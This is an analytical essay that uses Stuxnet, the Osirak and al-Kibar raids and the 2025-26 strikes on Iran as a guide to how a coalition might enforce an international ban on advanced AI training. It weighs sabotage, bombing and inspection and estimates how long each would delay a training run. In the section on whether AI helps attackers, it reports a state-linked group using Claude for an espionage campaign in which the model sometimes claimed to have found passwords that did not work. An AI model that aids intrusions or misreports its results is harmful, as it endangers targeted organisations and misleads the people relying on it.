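In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay combined the IAEA reports with the Albright group's analyses, technical studies of the malware and press accounts, and reached a lower estimate. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that Stuxnet "at best" produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

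Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage from Stuxnet circumstantial and inconclusive. She relied mainly on the IAEA's inventory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she accepts that enrichment might have grown faster without the worm but sees no setback in the period when it was supposedly active. She thinks Iran may have gained overall, because the attack taught it to protect its plants better and foreign governments relaxed, believing the programme was in trouble.

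The disagreement is largely about how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe. Lindsay's reading seems the most reasonable, because breaking 1,000 machines must have hurt Iran's program somewhat, even if production kept rising. Barzashka's idea that Iran gained overall is harder to test, because it depends on what foreign governments would have done if they had been more worried. None of these studies supports the claim by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, that Stuxnet may have set Iran back by five years or more. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

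Judging sabotage by Stuxnet alone may understate what it can do. In a talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay later described Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a 2020 explosion at Natanz that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and another blast and a blackout there the next year. Even so, Israel and the United States still considered Natanz worth bombing in June 2025.

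The operation may also have delayed a war. Some scholars whom Aanonsen reviews see cyberattacks as a way to relieve pressure for military action. If Stuxnet helped persuade Israel to put off an air raid, it may have delayed war for longer than it delayed Iran's uranium production. Aanonsen warns, though, that beliefs about the usefulness of cyberattacks come partly from experts and officials repeating them to each other.

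### A threat that nobody hears

Stuxnet was an attempt at denial, meaning that it aimed to obstruct Iran's uranium enrichment directly rather than pressure Iran into stopping. For most of its life it could not have worked as pressure, because Iranian managers blamed their own staff for the trouble and had received no demand linked to it. They had no reason to expect that stopping enrichment would bring relief.

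Secret sabotage can still discourage a government by making it lose confidence in its own program. Iran reportedly fired scientists and shut down large blocks of centrifuges while it looked for the fault. A government that saw its AI training runs fail repeatedly might conclude that its engineers were incompetent and give their funding to someone else. This works only while the government doesn't suspect sabotage.

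The attacker could instead announce what it can do. But in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with the political scientist Lucas Kello, Lindsay argues that most cyber weapons are useless for communicating threats because they depend on secrecy, and the target can readily fix a weakness once it hears about it. An air force, by contrast, can still use its bombers the day after flying them past the border.

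A coalition might get around this by making a general threat and keeping the method secret. After 2010 every government knew that the United States and Israel could reach machines with no internet connection, but that knowledge was not enough to stop the next attack. Such a reputation could make a non-signatory less sure that its project would succeed. But Iran kept enriching uranium even though it had more reason than anyone to believe the two countries could do this.

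Attackers have their own reasons for staying silent. According to MintPress News's summary of Sanger's reporting, Obama repeatedly worried that admitting to Stuxnet would give terrorists and hostile states a justification for their own attacks.

It is also hard to choose when to attack. In remarks quoted by Firstpost, Barzashka argues that Stuxnet came too early, and that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time for other measures if the attackers had waited until Iran was making weapons-grade uranium. A coalition could likewise save its malware for the last weeks of a dangerous training run. But the weakness that the malware exploits may disappear in the meantime, perhaps because of a routine software update. If the chance of that is 5% a month, the malware has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of still working after a year and a 29% chance after two.

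### Escape, blame and retaliation

Stuxnet reportedly reached about 100,000 computers, some of them in India, Pakistan and Indonesia (Aldrich, 2011, *Stuxnet*, blog post), but it was harmless to most of them. *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) contrasts this global reach with its makers' narrow targeting. Air raids on large industrial plants usually kill people, but Stuxnet killed nobody, according to Futter, a specialist on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

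The escape mainly hurt the attackers, because security companies around the world took the program apart and published what they found. As Lindsay points out in the exchange with Kello, Iran then received their expertise and software fixes for free. A coalition that lost control of its malware could expect security companies to help a non-signatory in the same way, and it would have trouble asking companies in its own countries to leave the vulnerabilities unpatched.

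The attacker's identity didn't stay secret either. Salehi blamed "Westerners" in November 2010, and Sanger's report named the United States and Israel in 2012, citing people who had taken part. But neither government claimed the attack, so Iran could still treat it as a minor nuisance and didn't have to retaliate at once, which was probably the main advantage of deniability.

Iran may have later retaliated for Stuxnet. In 2012 it attacked Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and destroyed 30,000 computers (Brookings 2018). Some scholars discussed by Aanonsen believe that Stuxnet led Iran's security services to invest heavily in cyberattacks. The order of events is consistent with this, but Iran had many other quarrels with Saudi Arabia and might have developed this ability anyway. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis 2012) points out that armed forces had been using cyberattacks since the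 1990s. If the attack on Aramco was revenge, it harmed a company in a third country. Members of a coalition enforcing an AI ban could similarly have their banks or power companies attacked over an operation they had known nothing about.

In a book chapter on the Carnegie Endowment's website, John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School calls Stuxnet preventive because it aimed to slow a suspected weapons programme, and an act of force because it did physical damage. Even covert sabotage may therefore raise the same legal questions as bombing.

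### What sabotage would do to a training run

Malware that stops a training run does less lasting damage than malware that destroys a centrifuge, because the run can restart from its last saved copy. If engineers save the model every six hours and malware shuts the site down, they lose three hours of training on average, plus the time it takes to clean the system and restart it.

If an attacker corrupts the calculation without anyone noticing, the delay is much longer, because every later copy of the model is also corrupted and the engineers have to go back to one from before the attack. The table uses invented numbers for a run that should take 100 days.

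| What happens | Training lost | Time to find and fix the fault | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible outage on day 60 | 3 hours | 7 days | About 7 days |
| Corruption from day 30, noticed on day 60 | 30 days | 14 days | 44 days |
| Corruption from day 30, noticed on day 100 | 70 days | 14 days | 84 days |
| The same, but no clean copy survives | 100 days | 14 days | 114 days |

Attackers can't just choose the bottom rows, because engineers test a model as it trains. If the engineers have a 20% chance of noticing the damage each day, they will find it after about five days on average. If the chance is 1%, they will take about 100 days, but a fault that subtle may leave the model nearly as good as it would have been. Stuxnet's makers faced the same problem. Lindsay thinks they avoided causing a catastrophic breakdown partly because they feared being caught, and that the need for secrecy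 limited what they could attempt.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a more general version of this limit, which Aanonsen summarises. Attackers who want more speed, damage or control over the effects usually have to give up some of the other two. The cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey replies that states have mostly avoided high-stakes operations, so past operations may understate what is possible. He adds that one operation can hit many systems at once and that the effects of repeated attacks accumulate. A coalition that feared extinction would have reason to take bigger risks than Bush or Obama did.

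An attacker would still have to get malware into the facility. Natanz shows that cutting a site off from the internet doesn't make it safe, since people still carry in software and spare parts. But isolation slows an attack, and the attacker needs a great deal of inside knowledge. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew details of its control equipment that the IAEA's own inspectors did not. The Bush administration reportedly approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, and Lindsay notes that this excludes the cost of the agencies that carried them out.

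Iran was also a careless defender. According to Lindsay, it used default passwords and left publicly known weaknesses unfixed. An AI company would probably do better, though not necessarily much better. Anthropic's isolated clusters are meant to protect model weights from theft, but they should also make sabotage harder.

Sabotage that takes years to prepare would be too slow to stop a small AI project. A non-signatory with 1,000 H100s would pass the MIRI agreement's limit in 29 days, so the coalition would need its access in place before the chips were switched on. If members made the chips, they could tamper with them before delivery. But customers would eventually find out, and many would then refuse to buy from the coalition. Beijing reportedly already suspects American chips of containing hidden vulnerabilities. If the coalition had promised its members a safe supply of monitored chips,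 sabotaging a shipment to someone else could make members stop trusting that promise.

How long the damage lasts depends on whether the state can repair or replace what it lost. Iran made its own centrifuges and could replace them. Most non-signatories couldn't make replacement AI chips, so sabotage that ruined chips would do far more lasting harm than sabotage that ruined one model, provided the embargo held. Even then, more efficient methods would make up for part of the loss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for the same result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a site that lost 11.5% of its chips, the same share that 1,000 centrifuges made up at Natanz, could do as much as before after about six weeks.

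Repeated attacks would cause a longer delay, but still a short one for a ban that may have to last decades. If the coalition got into the facility every two years and delayed the project by four months each time, ten years of work would take twelve.

### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI models that can find weaknesses in software could shorten the years of preparation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete some tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Models have improved considerably since then.

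Attackers have also used AI models outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. A false claim like that wastes time in a spying campaign, but it could expose a sabotage operation that had taken years to prepare.

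Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses first. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that repair software. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. Defenders who can repair their software within hours leave attackers much less time to exploit a flaw, but control systems in power and cooling equipment often go years without an update.

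These results don't settle which side gains more. A test on a simulated network can show that a model is good at breaking into computers, but saboteurs of an isolated datacenter would also need someone to get them inside and tell them how the site works, and AI is less help with that. On systems connected to the internet, the attacker probably has the advantage for now, because it needs only one weakness that the owner has missed or not yet fixed.

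A ban could shift the balance towards the defender. Natanz's staff had only ordinary security measures to protect it, whereas an AI project can also use its own models to guard its network. Under the MIRI agreement, coalition members could keep running their existing models but could not train stronger ones. At first, their models would probably be better than a small non-signatory's. But if the non-signatory kept training in secret for several years, the coalition might find itself attacking a network guarded by a more capable AI than any it was allowed to build.

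## Iraq from 1981 to 1998 and Syria in 2007: bombing a single site

Israel has twice bombed an unfinished reactor in peacetime, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Iraq then started a larger nuclear programme in secret. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild. Each target was a single building at a known location, which is roughly what people picture when they talk about bombing a datacenter.

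### The Osirak reactor

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and sold it a less suitable research reactor, Osirak, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Plutonium is the main alternative to highly enriched uranium as a bomb material. It forms inside a running reactor, and a separate plant must extract it from the fuel. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was allowed to own a reactor under IAEA inspection but not to build weapons.

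Israel had reason to be suspicious, because Saddam Hussein had said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) describes a private meeting in March 1979 at which he told officials that a bomb would let Iraq fight a long war against Israel without fearing Israel's nuclear weapons.

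Whether Osirak could have given Iraq a bomb depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could make, and Reiter collects several estimates of that. The last column assumes that a bomb needs 5 kg, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
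| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to avoid getting caught. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit at least monthly. Reiter puts the work for one bomb at about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kg. At ten movements a day, that would take four months. The work would also have used extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

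Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could evade the inspections. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, claiming that war damage made the building unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's case is stronger, but he was writing 24 years later and could draw on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, had to decide without that hindsight or those memoirs.

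Begin tried other methods first. Diplomacy with France and the United States failed. In 1979 Israeli agents bombed the reactor core in a French town while it awaited shipment, but only damaged it, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, and hit only secondary buildings.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace and destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium fuel the year before, but Iraq had not yet started the reactor. Once a reactor has been running, its fuel is intensely radioactive, and bombing it could contaminate the surrounding area, which here included Baghdad. Israel therefore had a fairly clear deadline to attack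 before Iraq started the reactor.

The diplomatic consequences for Israel were bearable. The United States held back four F-16s that Israel had ordered and voted for a Security Council resolution condemning the raid, according to Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel’s Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019). The head of the IAEA complained that Israel had attacked the agency's safeguards along with the reactor.

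### A larger programme, out of sight

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. An earlier article of hers, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear* (2011), says that Iraq had no organisation, staff or money set aside for building a bomb before June 1981, but had all three three months after the raid.

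Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, or 17.5 times the staff and 25 times the money. The dollar figures may be totals over several years rather than annual budgets. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase in both staff and funding at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak stood. Nobody can say how much of this growth would have happened without the raid.

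Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and later put him in charge. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that IAEA inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so the plants could be repaired quickly.

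The raid may also have changed the scientists' minds. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the programme, says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that he and his colleagues were so angry that they became willing to work on a weapon. Another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, claims that Saddam had ordered them to build one in 1979, but several people who knew the programme accuse Hamza of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion holds even if Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981, because her point is that he had done little about it.

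In the best defence of the raid, which Reiter summarises, Jeremy Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which was much harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this argument, that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Kenneth Pollack, a former US official, argues that the delay was just long enough to stop Saddam from ever getting a bomb, because inspectors shut the programme down after the war.

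Reiter has two good replies to Tamsett. Tamsett assumes that Osirak would have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's estimate. And by 1991 Iraq had not solved other problems that any bomb would pose, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core, so it probably wouldn't have had a weapon by then even with the reactor intact.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

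If Iraq had built a bomb in 1995, the raid would have delayed it by less than the 14 years in between, because Iraq was far from having one in 1981. If it would otherwise have had one in 1990, the delay would have been five years. But if, without the raid, inspectors would have kept Osirak harmless and Saddam would never have made a serious effort to build a bomb, the raid brought one closer. The second case seems somewhat more likely on Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, but it depends on guessing what Saddam would have done during a long war with Iran.

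### What the bombers missed in 1991

The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War. Many of the bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were, as Fuhrmann explains in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The ceasefire required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who found the secret programme and dismantled it. Its extent surprised them, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

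Iraq kept fuel for Osirak after the reactor was destroyed. Before the 1991 war it held 11.9 kg of lightly used, highly enriched French uranium, presumably most of the 1980 delivery, and a stock of Russian uranium. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the Iraqis later admitted they had planned to divert all of it after a routine IAEA inspection in November 1990. Inspectors eventually removed the uranium from Iraq.

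Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, and in January 1993 the United States punished it by firing cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, which the war had left largely intact. By December 1998 cooperation had collapsed and the inspectors had left. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, which they said would weaken its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Fuhrmann could find only one target related to nuclear weapons, a plant that held machine tools useful for making centrifuges.

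After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and never restarted it, so the 1998 bombing had almost no nuclear targets left to hit. But inspectors stayed away for nearly four years after Desert Fox, leaving other governments with no good way to check what Iraq was doing. Supporters of the invasion emphasised that uncertainty when arguing for it.

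Inspection worked better than bombing in Iraq, but Saddam let inspectors in only because he had just lost a war against a coalition with hundreds of thousands of troops. A coalition that had only bombed a single datacenter could not expect the same access.

### Al-Kibar and the advantages of saying nothing

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. The reactor was nearly complete, according to World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel’s 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor*.

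Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian site. The CIA agreed that the photographs showed a reactor but could find no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead (The Algemeiner, *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack*). Vice President Dick Cheney favoured a strike, while the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the national security adviser opposed it (Bass 2015, *A Surprise Out of Zion?*). Bush refused, and wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback" (quoted in Fuhrmann).

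Olmert ordered the raid anyway, and the feared backlash did not follow. Bush didn't reprimand him and offered to support Israel if Syria retaliated. Few governments condemned the attack. Syria denied having built a reactor, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about them.

Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, to act as though little had happened. If Olmert had defended the raid in front of the world's press, as Begin had defended the Osirak raid, Assad would have had to explain to his own army why he was doing nothing. Assad could also hardly protest at losing a secret reactor that he was supposed to have declared to the IAEA. His reasons for not retaliating are uncertain, and he may simply have feared losing a war with Israel.

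In 2007, a public statement of the kind the MIRI agreement requires would probably have made retaliation more likely. Assad would have learned little from it, since he already knew what Israel had hit and why. A datacenter raid would be harder to keep quiet, because many datacenters are near cities and customers notice when one goes offline.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor, whereas Iraq could assign thousands of people to its nuclear programme and buy centrifuge technology from West Germany. Braut-Hegghammer argues in a 2016 article that weak states under personal dictators usually lack the institutions to run a nuclear programme, even with foreign help. She thought any attempt by Assad to revive Syria's programme would probably fail.

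The Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011, makes it hard to credit the raid alone for Syria's failure to rebuild. But Assad had three and a half years before the war and isn't known to have restarted his nuclear program, whereas Saddam restarted his three months after the 1981 raid.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the outcome of an attack depends partly on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and it may struggle to find another supplier. A state with an advanced programme can repair the damage faster, and its leaders may hurry to get a bomb before the next attack. Syria fits this pattern well, but Iraq doesn't. By her account, Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, so the pattern suggests it should have given up. She adds that a state's other security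 problems also matter, and Iraq was nine months into its war with Iran.

### How much two peacetime raids can prove

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had opposing foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

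Another team later reran the numbers and got the same result for past fighting. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate its effect at 2.845 on the scale of their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006, so the 95% confidence interval is

2.845 ± 1.96 × 1.006, or about 0.9 to 4.8.

Past fighting is therefore clearly associated with attacks, but the top of that range is more than five times the bottom.

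The finding about the expected consequences of an attack is odd, because Fuhrmann himself gives examples of leaders who held back because of them, including Bush. India's government planned to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but dropped the idea partly because it feared condemnation. The difference may arise because the study covers attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. The prospect of serious consequences might well stop a government from ordering a raid even if it didn't stop the government from planning one.

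Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, and that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Advocates of an AI ban believe an ASI would be equally dangerous whoever built it, so a coalition enforcing the ban would have to threaten a friendly democracy as convincingly as an old enemy. A friendly democracy that knew this history would probably not take the threat very seriously.

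The same two researchers also examined whether attacks work, using 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The raids that helped came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker's legal case is also weakest.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar. Even if both succeeded, two cases can't rule out a success rate as low as 22%, because raids with that rate would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). Scholars also dispute whether Osirak was a success. And Israel chose both targets because it thought it could destroy them, so the strikes are weak evidence about targets that an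 air force would judge too hard to destroy.

The 2012 article also said an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought openly. That forecast was wrong, as Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But the two countries had exchanged missile fire in 2024, which fits the article's link between past fighting and attacks on nuclear sites.

### A reactor and a datacenter

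France agreed to sell Iraq the Osirak reactor in 1975, and it was still unfinished six years later. After the raid, France declined to rebuild it, and Iraq's plan for a secret replacement never got beyond theoretical studies. A datacenter's owner can recover faster, because new chips will run in any building with enough power and cooling. If an embargo kept the owner from buying new chips, though, a destroyed datacenter would be hard to replace, as Osirak was.

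Partial damage also matters less to a datacenter. A reactor with a wrecked core makes no plutonium, but the chips that survive a raid can be moved and used again. (Iraq likewise meant to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak.) An H100 at 40% use performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the number of chips that can reach the MIRI agreement's limit within a year is

10^24 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) = about 79.

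If a state had 10,000 chips, the coalition would have to destroy more than 99% of them to hold the state below the limit for a year. A heavy raid on a single hall might destroy that many if all the chips were there, but not if the state had kept 2% of them in a warehouse as spares.

Neither a reactor nor a datacenter is dangerous before it starts up, but a reactor leaves more time to act afterwards. Even on Israel's estimate, Osirak would have had to run for more than seven months to make enough plutonium for one bomb, whereas 10,000 chips would pass the limit in under three days. Israel bombed Osirak before it started up, but the coalition would have no physical reason to strike a datacenter that early. A datacenter doesn't become radioactive, so bombing it during a training run wouldn't contaminate a city.

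Its real deadline would be when somebody copied the finished weights to another site, and outsiders probably wouldn't see that happen. Portable material can survive the destruction of the building it was meant for, as the French uranium did. Inspectors could account for the uranium by weighing it and checking it against French delivery records, but they couldn't account for a file this way, because a government that hands over one copy may have kept others.

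A raid might also lead the state to split its remaining chips among small sites, which are much harder to find. Iraq did much the same after 1981. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center brief that a successful raid can give outsiders a false sense of security.

The coalition might also lose its best source of information. Foreign technicians worked at Osirak but not in Iraq's later programme. If a foreign cloud company ran the datacenter, its engineers would know what was being trained there and how many chips the site had, but they would probably leave the country after the first bombing.

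## Iran in 2025 and 2026: bombing a dispersed programme

Iran's nuclear programme was a much harder target than a single reactor. By June 2025 Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, some dug into mountains, and its engineers had been enriching uranium for almost twenty years. Israel and the United States bombed the programme that month and began a much larger war with Iran the following February. By early December 2026 that war had not ended, and inspectors could not say where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

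### Twenty years of threats and one deal

An Iranian exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on the programme, four of which imposed sanctions. American presidents repeatedly said that force remained an option, and Israel threatened to attack on its own. Iran kept enriching uranium and built a second plant, Fordow, under a mountain.

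Pressure produced a large result only once, when it was combined with an offer to lift sanctions. Under a deal reached in 2015, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, accepted wider inspections and shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. In February 2021, Iran also stopped giving the IAEA early designs of new plants and access to undeclared sites, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Two months later it began enriching to 60%, which is technically close to the 90% needed for bombs.

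In March 2025 Trump offered new talks with a two-month deadline and publicly threatened to bomb Iran if there was no deal. Talks began in April with Oman as mediator, but Washington later demanded that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and Iran refused. On 31 May the IAEA criticised Iran's cooperation in a confidential report, and Israel urged other governments to "act now", according to Fortune (2025). The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

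### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due. It bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders. Israel called the attacks "pre-emptive" on the grounds that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon, according to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025), but in the sense used here they were preventive. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so an Iranian nuclear attack can't have been imminent.

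Fordow's halls lie perhaps 80 metres or more underground, too deep for any Israeli bomb to reach. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had called the action "intentionally limited" (Hansard, 2025). A ceasefire began two days after the strikes.

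The IAEA judges that the June strikes affected an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants it knew to be working. Thirteen other facilities were unaffected. The agency could not judge whether the new plant at Isfahan was affected because it had never learned exactly where the plant was.

The uranium probably survived. On the eve of the attack Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was at 60%. The IAEA counts 25 kg of the fissile isotope as enough for one bomb, which gives

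440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 = about 10 bombs,

if Iran enriched the material a little further. Destroying most of the stock would therefore not have been enough, since even a tenth of it could make one bomb. Iran kept some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, as the IAEA disclosed in a report described in The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*. General Dan Caine, America's top military officer, reportedly told senators that parts of that site were too deep for the big bombs.

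Much of the expertise survived too. Israel's ambassador to France said the campaign had killed at least 14 scientists, but the nuclear centre at Isfahan alone employs thousands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A few of the dead may have been very hard to replace, particularly if they knew how to build a warhead. Outsiders can't judge how much of that knowledge their surviving colleagues also have.

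### How long was the delay?

Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within two weeks, official bodies had published or leaked four less sweeping estimates of how long the strikes had delayed it, ranging from months to many years.

| Source | Claim in mid-2025 | How the claim looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | A delay of a few months | Nobody has shown that Iran resumed enrichment, so this was probably too short for the large plants |
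| The Pentagon | One to two years, probably nearer two | Plausible, but the second war began before the time was up |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Israel attacked again after eight months, partly over the nuclear programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could run some centrifuges again within months | Possible, but his inspectors can't check |

These bodies were partly measuring different things. Rebuilding a plant with thousands of centrifuges might take years, but finishing the enrichment for one bomb would need only a few hundred, because most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Iran would still have to recover the uranium, turn it into metal and build a working warhead. Israel's bombing of the conversion plant at Isfahan may have made the metal harder to produce. An analyst's estimate of the delay would therefore depend on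 whether they thought Iran had hidden spare centrifuges and whether they thought it could replace the conversion plant.

Grossi gave some support to the longer estimates in October 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes him as telling the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. But satellite images don't show what happens inside tunnels, and Iran would have little reason to rebuild at a site that two air forces have already bombed. The IAEA has not been able to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many machines Iran has in storage.

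In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of a new site that Iran is digging inside a mountain at Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and a buried complex near Natanz. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) reports that the first signs of work date from December 2025, six months after the first bombing. The security perimeter will enclose about 50 square kilometres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. The institute can't tell what the site is for. It says it can't rule out a nuclear purpose, but the site could equally be for missiles.

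A coalition that bombed an AI programme would face the same kind of disagreement, and copied weights would be even harder to trace than uranium.

### How the inspectors lost track

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency stopped inspections when Israel attacked, and it withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

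Some cooperation continued at first. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes an agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the damaged ones. The remaining undamaged facility was still under construction and contained no uranium.

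Diplomatic disputes kept getting in the way of inspections. European governments triggered the return of the old UN sanctions in late September. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February Iran wrote that an end to military threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered that Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors did not depend on whether it felt threatened. He was probably right about the law, but Iran had an obvious practical worry that an air force could use an inspector's report on what had survived to choose its next targets.

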